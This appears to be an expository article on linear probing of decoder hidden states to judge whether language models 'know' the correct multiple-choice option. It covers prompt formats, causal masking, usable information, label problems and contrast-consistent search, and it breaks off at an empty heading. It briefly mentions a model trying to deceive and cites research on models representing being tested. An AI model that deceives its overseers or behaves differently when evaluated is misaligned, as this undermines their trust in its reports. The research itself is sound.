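# Probing answer options layer by layer in transformer decoders to assess what a model knows

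## How a decoder handles answer options, and what a probe is

Layer-wise probing of answer options assesses what a language model knows from its internal activity rather than from the answers it gives. A researcher runs a multiple-choice question through the model, records the vectors computed at each layer, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from those vectors which option is correct. If the probe succeeds on questions outside its training set, the vectors at that layer carry information about the right answer, whatever the model outputs. Probes have long been used to analyze neural networks. Multiple-choice questions are a natural use for them because, according to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, they are the most common type of benchmark for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions.

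The example throughout is the question "What contains seeds?", with the answer options human, pumpkin, soda can and leaf. Pumpkin is correct, and the other three are distractors. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to illustrate short-answer items.

### From the question to a next-token probability

Most current language models are decoders, which are transformers that read text left to right and predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token of the question into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 and Qwen3 8B has 36. Within a layer, attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and researchers call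 this running total the residual stream. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A 30-token prompt produces one list per token at each of the model's 32 layers, or 960 in total, and anyone probing the model has to choose which to use.

The choice matters because of causal masking. Attention in a decoder gives zero weight to later tokens, so the hidden states at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the prompt lists the four options in order, the hidden states at "pumpkin" can depend on the question and on "human", but not on "soda can" or "leaf" at any layer. Replacing "leaf" with "tomato" would give the question two right answers, but the hidden states at "pumpkin" would not change. Only the hidden states at "leaf", the last option, and at the tokens after it can combine information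 about all four options.

To predict what comes next, the model uses the hidden state of the last token after the last layer. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, write the step as

scores = W_U · LN(h_L,T)

where h_L,T is the hidden state of the final token T after the final layer L, LN is a normalisation that rescales it, and W_U is a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The hundreds of other hidden states affect the prediction only through what attention has carried from them, directly or by way of later tokens, into this one vector.

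### Listing the options or scoring them one at a time

There are two common ways to put the seeds question to a decoder. A lettered prompt lists everything at once and asks for a label:

> What contains seeds?
> A. human
> B. pumpkin
> C. soda can
> D. leaf
> Answer:

The evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. This requires one run of the model. Separate scoring requires four runs, because the evaluator appends each option to the question on its own (first "human", then "pumpkin", and so on) and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. No run contains more than one option, so the order of the options cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out.

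*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) traces separate scoring to the 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3, and the lettered prompt to Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the MMLU benchmark of academic and professional questions. Depending on the paper, separate scoring is also called "cloze" or "completion" scoring, and the lettered prompt "symbol-based", "joint" or "formatted" multiple choice.

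When options are scored separately, the probability of each one depends on how common the phrase is in English and how many tokens it has, as well as on whether it answers the question. In an invented example, a model gives the single token "pumpkin" a probability of 0.02 and the two tokens of "soda can" probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. The product for "soda can" is 0.005, so "pumpkin" scores higher. A common correction for length takes the nth root of the product for an option of n tokens. The square root of 0.005 is about 0.07, so "soda can" now scores higher. Another correction divides the option's probability by its probability without the question, to remove the advantage of common phrases.

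These choices can change accuracy considerably. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, gave GPT-3 science questions from the OpenBookQA dataset, with five solved examples in the prompt. Under separate scoring, its accuracy was 35.0% with no correction, 46.8% with the correction for length and 57.4% with the correction for common phrases. With a lettered prompt, it was 41.4%. But Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on computer code, scored 83.0% with the lettered prompt and 65.6% with the best variant of separate scoring.

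Which format gives higher accuracy also depends on the kind of question. Lee and colleagues compared the formats on 22 more recent models, without solved examples. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, average accuracy was 89.1% with lettered prompts and 62.6% with separate scoring. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest continuation of a short scene, it was 34.4% with lettered prompts and 70.8% with separate scoring. Their explanation is that continuing a scene resembles what decoders do in training, while many exam questions make sense only with the options in view. That seems plausible, and it fits the seeds question, where a decoder can give most of its probability to "fruit" without being wrong, even though "fruit" is not one of the options.

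Probing studies use both formats, but they read the model's hidden states instead of its output probabilities. With separate scoring, a researcher takes the hidden state at the end of "What contains seeds? pumpkin", then does the same for the other options. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model behaviour, does this with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. With a lettered prompt, a researcher can take a single hidden state at the end of the whole prompt, as *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does, or one state for each option at some point inside the list.

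### What a linear probe computes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a frozen model to predict a chosen label. For a label with two values, such as correct or wrong, it computes

score = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score into a probability.

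This example uses vectors of three numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose the hidden state at the end of "What contains seeds? pumpkin" is (0.8, −0.5, 1.2), and training produced w = (1.5, 2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.3. The score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.5, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.62. Suppose the same w and b give scores of −1.2 for human, −2.0 for soda can and 0.1 for leaf, which become probabilities of 0.23, 0.12 and 0.52. Pumpkin has the highest score, so a probe that chooses among the four options gets the question right. A probe that classifies each pair separately would also label leaf correct, because its probability is above 0.5.

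When the researcher reads only one hidden state for the whole lettered prompt, the probe has to compute four scores from the same vector. It uses a separate list of weights and a bias for each label, and a softmax replaces the sigmoid. If the scores for A to D are 0.2, 1.4, −0.5 and 0.9, the probabilities are about 0.15, 0.49, 0.07 and 0.29, and the prediction is B. This probe has learned to predict a letter and has no direct access to what the letter stands for, which is pumpkin for B in this question and something else in the next.

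The decoder's own final step has nearly the same form as a probe, with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder learned these weights while training to predict text, whereas the researcher fits the probe's weights to labels, usually from an answer key.

To train a probe, the researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand questions through the decoder, stores the hidden states from the chosen token at every layer, and pairs them with the labels. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to reduce the probe's errors on those pairs. The decoder is frozen: none of its own weights change, so its answers stay the same. Each layer gets its own probe, trained independently. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 32 two-way probes with 4,097 learned numbers each, or about 131,000 in total, compared with 8 billion in the model. Plotting the probes' accuracy on held-out questions against the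 layer number gives a depth curve.

Because the probes are independent, those that do well at layers 15 and 25 may have different weights. The curve shows how well *some* linear probe works at each layer.

### Where the idea came from

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed training a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on each layer of a network. They compared probes to thermometers, which can measure temperature in many places at once without changing it. Their networks classified images. In ResNet-50, a standard model at the time, probes trained to identify the object in a photograph had an error rate of 0.99 on the raw input, 0.76 about halfway through the network and 0.31 at the last block, and the error fell almost steadily in between.

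Successive layers cannot add information about the photograph that was absent from the input, but they can gradually put that information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a dump of the image file as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information as the picture, but nobody could use it to notice the lion in time to react. A decoder as a whole likewise gains no information that was not already in the prompt or in its weights. However, the hidden state at "Answer:" can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from the options.

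Work on language had started slightly earlier, in 2015 according to Belinkov (2021), whose *Probing Classifiers* is a critical review of the method. That year, two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, called them "diagnostic classifiers" and used them to test competing hypotheses. They had trained small recurrent networks, which process one word at a time, to work out sums such as five minus ((two minus three) plus seven), and wanted to know how the best one did it. A network that solves the innermost bracket first should hold the value −1 after the word "three", while one that keeps a running total for the whole expression should hold 6. Across 5,000 expressions of nine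 numbers, the values that a classifier read from the hidden states correlated at 0.95 with the running total and only 0.52 with the bracket-by-bracket values. They deliberately used a linear classifier so that it would read out what the network had computed and do as little computing as possible itself.

Belinkov also gives the general definition of a probe that most later work assumes. A model f maps an input x to an output, and f_l(x) is its representation of x at layer l. A probing classifier g maps f_l(x) to some property z. For the seeds question, x is the prompt and z might be "correct" or "wrong". The accuracy of g at layer 20, for example, depends on the type of classifier and its training examples as well as on the model and the model's training data.

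### Why researchers apply probes to answer options

A benchmark score reflects both what a model knows and how well it handles the multiple-choice format. To answer B, a decoder has to favour pumpkin over the other options and also connect pumpkin with the letter B, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call symbol binding. Symbol binding can fail independently of knowledge. When they gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, the model gave the highest probability to A, and it still did when they put French beans first and pizza last. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) call multiple choice a "meta-task" because the model has to manage the format on top of the question itself.

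Wiegreffe and colleagues built a test that requires no prior knowledge. Its prompts state the answer (corn is yellow; what colour is corn?) and then list four colours with letters. Every model they tried got every question right when the prompt asked for the colour word. Some of the same models did badly when they had to give the letter, and those errors can only come from the format. *MHGraphBench* (2026), a benchmark of mental-health knowledge that accepts only a letter, warns that a model may also lose marks by adding an explanation or naming two letters, so a score near chance need not mean ignorance.

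A probe reads the hidden states instead of the model's reply. If it can pick out pumpkin from a model that answers A to everything, missing information is not the only possible explanation for the model's low score. In related work, *InnerThoughts* (Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small neural network on the last token's hidden states from all layers and let it choose the answer in place of the model's own final step. This considerably improved results on a set of hard benchmarks. The network is more flexible than a linear probe and learned from training questions, so some of the gains may come from that training rather than from what the decoder held.

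All of this requires access to the hidden states, but commercial services generally return only text, sometimes with token probabilities. The published studies therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues probe three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Wong and colleagues probe one with 3 billion and one with 8 billion. One exception is a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind, which examined the internals of Chinchilla, DeepMind's own closed model with 70 billion parameters.

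## What must be true for a probe result to show knowledge

Suppose a linear probe at layer 20 of a decoder picks the correct option on 80% of held-out questions, while the model's own answers are right on only 50%. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows many answers it does not give. By itself, though, the result shows only that the correct option is linearly decodable, meaning that a linear probe can recover it from hidden states outside its training set. The conclusion about knowledge needs further premises:

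- The hidden states hold the relevant content in a linear form.
- What the answer key marks as correct is also what the model treats as correct.
- The model worked out the answer, and the probe only read it off.
- The model uses the signal that the probe reads.

The linearity premise matters most when a probe does badly, because the content may be present in a nonlinear form, while the other premises matter most when the probe does well. A researcher who defines knowledge only as scoring right options above wrong ones doesn't need the premise about use, but still needs the others.

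None of these premises concerns how much information the hidden states contain. That quantity turns out to be nearly useless for assessing knowledge.

### The prompt already contains the information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument about grammar. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an answer Y and a hidden state R, it is

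I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing anything, and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty left after seeing the hidden state. If A, B, C and D are correct equally often, H(Y) is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of four letters.

A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits this quantity. For any function f,

I(Y; f(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

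Processing a prompt cannot add information about its answer. A frozen decoder is a function of the prompt, so no hidden state can carry more information about the answer than the prompt does. The prompt already carries all 2 bits, because the answer key assigns one letter to each prompt. For example, "What contains seeds?" with its four options fixes the answer as B. A reader with enough knowledge and computing power could work out the answer from the prompt alone.

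Pimentel and colleagues prove a stronger result for BERT, which, unlike a decoder, reads text in both directions. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle reconstruct a sentence from its vectors, so the vectors hold exactly as much information as the sentence. The researchers consider this assumption mild, although they ignore the rounding of numbers in real computers.

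The same reasoning applies to the hidden states of a whole prompt in a decoder. The single vector at "Answer:" gains information as attention brings in the options, but one layer is enough to make it depend on every earlier token, and from then on it may contain all 2 bits. The argument also holds for a decoder with random weights, so mutual information cannot distinguish a model that knows about pumpkins from one that knows nothing.

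Researchers can only estimate mutual information, and a probe's performance gives a lower bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex. They used deep networks to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors in eleven languages, and compared them with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vectors did better in five languages and the same or slightly worse in six. In theory, they contain at least as much information as fastText's, since a BERT vector also determines which word it belongs to. The shortfall came from limited training data. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there is, but they offer no way to measure ease of extraction.

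### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do offer one. They first fix a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The usable information is then

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

H_V(Y | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | r)

Here f(y | r) is the probability that reader f assigns to the correct answer y given the hidden state r. The minimum selects the best reader in the family V. H_V(Y) is the same minimum for readers that receive no hidden state and so must assign the same probabilities every time. If V contains every possible function, the formula reduces to ordinary mutual information.

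The lettered-prompt probe in the seeds example gave B a probability of 0.49, and −log₂ 0.49 is about 1.03. If the probe gave the correct letter 0.49 on every question, the usable information would be at least 2 − 1.03 = 0.97 bits, since another linear probe might do better. At an early layer where no linear probe can beat 0.25 for each letter, it would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits. So usable information can rise from 0 to about 1 bit between two layers that both hold the full 2 bits.

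Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the decrypted text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the reader's data instead and similarly shows that processing can increase what a reader learns from a limited number of examples.

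A curve of linear-probe accuracy by layer roughly plots usable information, with V as the set of linear classifiers. The plot is rough because accuracy only records whether the correct option ranked first. A probe that gives every correct letter a probability of 0.49 and one that gives it 0.99 can both score 100%. The best probe in V must also be estimated from a finite sample, and a flexible family of probes can overfit.

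### If the content is not linear

Restricting the readers to linear probes makes the measure meaningful, but it can also miss information that the hidden states contain. In an invented model, each hidden state consists of two numbers. Correct options lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and wrong ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally often. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every correct option and −1 for every wrong one, so the hidden states fully determine whether an option is correct. Yet no straight line separates the two groups, and a linear probe gets its best average log probability by giving every option 0.5. The hidden states therefore carry 1 bit of information about correctness, none of which is linearly usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the more general point that highly non-linear encodings can be rich in total information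 but poor in usable information.

Real models encode some features linearly and others nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of hidden states. It distinguishes a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers only some. The strong version is false because language models represent, for example, days of the week and months in a circle and the numbers in addition problems in a spiral. Many examples support the weak version, including sentiment and the latitude and longitude of places, but they don't guarantee that models also represent the correctness of an answer option linearly.

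The main proofs of linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the model scores the next token, so a claim about an earlier layer, such as layer 20 of 32, has to rest on experiments.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) found linear representations for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. If that holds more widely, a linear probe will underestimate what a model knows about obscure facts and skew comparisons between easy and hard subjects.

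A poor score can also come from the wrong choice of label. Nanda and colleagues (2023) used linear probes to read the positions of Othello pieces from the hidden states of a small model trained on game records. Probes trained to distinguish black from white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy on the same hidden states rose to 99% at the fourth layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. For answer options, this means that a probe for "this option is correct" may succeed even if a probe for "the answer is B" fails.

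### Correct according to whom?

A knowledge probe learns from an answer key, so its labels record what the test's writers consider correct. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that many other properties coincide with truth on any dataset with clear, settled answers, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". A probe that had learned either of these instead of truth would get the same score.

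Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found a case where such a coincidence probably mattered. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly" and reported high accuracy, but their datasets contained no negations. Adding sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts reduced accuracy from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The original probes had therefore not learned to detect truth in general.

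Scoring a probe against an answer key can also mislead when the model is mistaken. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that leaves contain seeds, and treats "leaf" as correct throughout, but the key marks "leaf" wrong and "pumpkin" right. A probe that prefers "leaf" scores lower even though it has read the model accurately, while one that prefers "pumpkin" scores higher for an answer the model rejects. Ideally, the labels would record what the model knows, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing that.

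Herrmann and Levinstein recommend testing on questions where the model can be expected to hold true beliefs, much as someone learning an unknown language would start with remarks about the weather before moving on to monetary policy. This is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow when probes are used for assessment, because a hard professional exam is interesting only when nobody knows in advance which answers the model has. A better design might train the probe on easy questions and apply it to hard ones, which works only if the same direction represents correctness in both.

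### Whether the model does the work and uses the result

A full language model used as the probe could in principle reconstruct the question from the hidden states and answer it from its own knowledge. It would then score well at every layer, but its scores would measure the probe's knowledge rather than the probed model's.

Someone assessing what a model knows needs to separate the model's contribution from the probe's. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the hidden states encode the property" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy because their definition, based on mutual information, does not distinguish the two. That is a reason not to use their definition here. A linear probe adds little computation of its own, and it somewhat resembles the start of each later decoder layer, which applies linear maps to a normalised hidden state. Content that a linear probe can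 read is therefore in a form that the next layer could use. However, the probe still learns from labelled examples, and its weights can pick up regularities in the questions that are unrelated to the model's knowledge.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the next layer uses the content the probe detects. A probe at layer 20 depends only on the first 20 layers, so deleting layers 21 to 32 or replacing their weights with random numbers would leave its accuracy unchanged, even though the model's answers would become nonsense. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) states more generally that different mechanisms can produce identical probing accuracy. To find out whether the model uses the signal, a researcher has to intervene on the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

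### Criteria for representation and belief

Philosophers' criteria for when an internal state represents something include whether the system uses it. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding divides a model into an upstream part, which produces a hidden state, and a downstream part, which turns it into an output. She proposes that a pattern of hidden states represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the hidden states could in principle misrepresent the property. She intends these criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition.

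Misrepresentation is meant to explain failures. A hidden state that marked leaf as correct and led the later layers to answer D would misrepresent the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The criterion also conflicts with the idea that representing is just carrying information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so, which leaves no room for error.

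The dispute affects how to interpret a probe's errors. When a probe wrongly ranks "leaf" above "pumpkin", either the hidden state misrepresents the answer or the probe misreads a hidden state that represents it correctly. A 20% error rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Belief is more demanding. Some researchers doubt that a language model can have beliefs at all, because it only predicts the next token. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they came to track the truth in some domains. They consider it an open question whether any language model does the same, and propose four criteria for answering it, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

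Accuracy corresponds to Harding's information criterion and is the only criterion that a depth curve can meet. To meet it, the probe must do well on held-out questions about which the model is likely to have true beliefs.

Coherence means that the beliefs a probe reads off are consistent with one another. They should stay the same when a statement is reworded, reverse when it is negated, and extend to combinations such as "pumpkins contain seeds and soda cans do not". A single accuracy figure cannot show this, and neither can the sum of a softmax probe's probabilities, because the formula makes it 1 for any hidden state. The two-way probe in the seeds example has no such constraint, and its probabilities of 0.62, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.52 sum to 1.49, which is too much for a question with one right answer. A better test would include questions such as "Which of these does not contain seeds?"

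Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. A probe trained and tested on a mixture of biology and law might rely on a different pattern for each, so a test of uniformity should train it on biology and apply it to law. Herrmann and Levinstein see some weak evidence against uniformity in a study by Marks and Tegmark (2023), where the direction that separated true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. They add that a uniform method can read different layers for different sentences, provided it specifies which layer to read for each. In the same study, probes worked better at later layers for logically complex sentences.

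Finally, no depth curve can establish use, for the reason given above. Use is also harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a researcher changes a representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should switch from "are" to "is". But the effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since a model that is trying to deceive also benefits from true beliefs.

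### Searching for knowledge without labels

If the answer key causes problems, a probe can be trained without one. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe using only the logical relation between a statement and its negation.

The method starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and writes out each one with both answers. For "Does a pumpkin contain seeds?", x⁺ is the text ending in "Yes" and x⁻ the text ending in "No". The researcher records a hidden state for each, then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from every "Yes" state and does likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the final word. The probe converts the results into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that each text is true. Training minimises the average of

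loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. For p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. When both are 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

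Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so minimizing it does not determine which side means "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both options and kept the more accurate one, which uses a small amount of information from the labels.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a probe trained without labels, on six models and ten datasets. When one model that had trained on most of the datasets was excluded, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one label, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. GPT-J, the only decoder-only model, scored 61.7% with CCS, 56.0% with its own answers and 78.1% with the labelled probe. In another test, where the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's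 own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to still hold the right answers when it gave wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions is consistent in this way, although Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would be. For example, let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. More answer options would not help. With four, the natural extension is to require probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 1, and "choose the longest option" satisfies that perfectly if no options tie for longest.

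The proof shows that such probes exist, not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments, several of them on Chinchilla. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review prompt. Accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated what a character called Alice thought of the film, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have been detecting something simpler, such as whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

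CCS seems to find whichever feature is most prominent once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), the original method implicitly assumes that this feature will be knowledge. Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups could help a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the truth.

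Their labelled probes, by contrast, worked well in all the experiments, including those with distractions. The hidden states still contained the information about the reviews, and the labels directed the probe to it. Training with an answer key therefore keeps a knowledge probe from learning features that vary independently of correctness, such as the word "banana", but the probe can still learn a feature that coincides with correctness throughout the training set.

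## Presenting the options and choosing the token to read

Before training a probe, a researcher has to decide how to present the options, which token's hidden state to read, and which label to pair with it. These decisions limit what the probe can find, however well it is trained.

In the lettered version of the seeds question, the second option appears as "B. pumpkin", followed by a line break. A researcher could read the hidden state at the letter B, at the word "pumpkin" or at the line break. Other candidates are the line break after "leaf", where the list ends, and the last token before the model's answer. Because of causal masking, the hidden state at each of these tokens depends only on that token and the ones before it.

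### What the hidden state at each token can reflect

The letter B comes before "pumpkin", so its hidden state can reflect only the question and the option before it, "human". Wong and colleagues saw signs of this in the hidden states at the letters, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The states clustered by position in the list, with those for the first option separate from the rest. Within the clusters, mostly in the middle layers, they also separated by whether the *preceding* option was correct.

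By the line break after "pumpkin", the model has processed enough text to judge whether pumpkins contain seeds, but some questions require comparing the options. Suppose a question asks which of these planets is the largest: Mars, Saturn, Earth or Venus. Saturn is correct only because Jupiter is not an option. Even if the model has learned the size of every planet, it cannot tell at the line break after "Saturn" whether that option is correct, because Jupiter might come next.

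Later line breaks can also reflect more of the list than earlier ones. A probe that scores all four and picks the highest therefore compares a score for "human" computed without the other options with a score for "leaf" that may reflect the earlier mention of "pumpkin". Reporting accuracy separately for each position of the correct option would show whether this affects accuracy.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, measured how much causal masking can lower a model's accuracy. They gave 21 decoders reading-comprehension questions and placed the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage last, which was about what the models scored with no passage. For models that read in both directions, such as BERT, the order made almost no difference. The decoders' final token could attend to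 the passage in either order, but when the passage came last, the hidden states at the options could not reflect it. When the passage came first, blocking attention from the options to the passage reduced accuracy to 42.5%.

Researchers probing the options should therefore put any passage before them. Ok and Lee also found that when the options came first, repeating them after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. Repeating the options could also help with comparisons, because in the second copy of the list even "human" comes after "leaf", so its hidden state can reflect all four options.

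### Which token best represents an option

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, compared several tokens that might represent an option. They worked with attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, and measured how strongly the last token of the prompt matched a chosen token of each option. The full stop after the option's text and the line break worked best. Averaging over the tokens of the text worked poorly, and the option's letter was almost useless unless the prompt included solved examples.

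With five solved examples, the letter worked well for certain heads. This is compatible with causal masking. If the final token encodes "second in the list", a head can match it to the letter B, which also encodes that position, even if B's hidden state contains nothing about pumpkins. The match then shows what the final token encodes.

Another advantage of the line break is that it is nearly the same token after every option, whereas the option's last word varies. Tokenisers sometimes merge the line break with a full stop or a second line break, so Wong and colleagues read whichever token ended the option.

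Some researchers instead average the hidden states over many tokens, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does. This choice can change the conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for signs that models represent being tested, and measures success by AUROC. For answer options, AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct option scores above a randomly drawn wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. In one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, the last token gave an AUROC near chance in the middle and late layers, while averaging over tokens gave about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. A value that far below 0.5 means that the probe separated the two groups but ranked them in reverse, so the averaged states contained a signal that reading only the last token would have missed. Wang and colleagues therefore interpret a failed probe as a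 result about that particular probe, prompt and token position.

The last token before the answer differs between studies. Wong and colleagues end their prompts with "Answer: (", so the last token is an opening bracket, while other prompts end with a colon. The bracket makes a bare letter the likely next token. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, similarly chose their prompt ending so that Chinchilla would concentrate its probability on one token instead of spreading it over several nearly identical ones. Llama's tokeniser, for example, treats "A" with and without a space before it as different tokens. According to Tulchinskii and colleagues, leaving out that space in the solved examples often noticeably reduces performance.

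### Reading the options one at a time

When options are scored separately, the probe usually reads the last token of each question-answer pair. Separate scoring treats all four options alike and removes the letters, but the model can never compare the options. It therefore cannot determine whether Saturn is the right answer to the planet question, wherever Saturn stood in the original list.

*LUMOS* reads the last token that is not padding, the filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. It takes wrong answers from the model's own output where possible, and otherwise picks them at random from the remaining options. Using the model's output gives plausible wrong answers, but it may also introduce a confound. If the model tends to produce the wrong answers but often doesn't produce the right ones, a probe can do well partly by detecting how likely the model is to produce an answer.

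The probe can also make the comparison that the model cannot. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* describes a ranking probe for two candidate answers to the same question:

score = w · (h₁ − h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the vectors for the two candidates, and a positive score favours the first. In the earlier example with three-number vectors, w · h was 0.8 for pumpkin and 0.4 for leaf before adding the bias, so the score for pumpkin against leaf is 0.4. Swapping the two candidates gives −0.4, so pumpkin wins in either order. Because the formula has no bias term, the probe cannot favour a candidate for being first. But the probe makes the comparison, so a good ranking does not show that the model compared the answers.

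Wang and colleagues used both formats on two benchmarks that mainly require knowledge, BioMixQA and SciQ, and two that mainly require reasoning, LogiQA and MathQA. They probed the hidden state just before the model's answer to find the layers at which the correct option was linearly decodable. They also separately appended a correct and a wrong answer to each question and measured how differently the model represented the two texts.

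The format matters most for models that struggle with letters. Lieberum and colleagues tested three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 26%, close to chance, when they compared the probabilities of the letters, and 32% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%. On an artificial task that only required choosing the option that matched a given word, the 7-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. If a probe failed to recover the correct letter from such a model's last token, that might reflect the format more than a lack of knowledge, so reading each option separately would be a fairer test.

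### The answer key or the model's own choice

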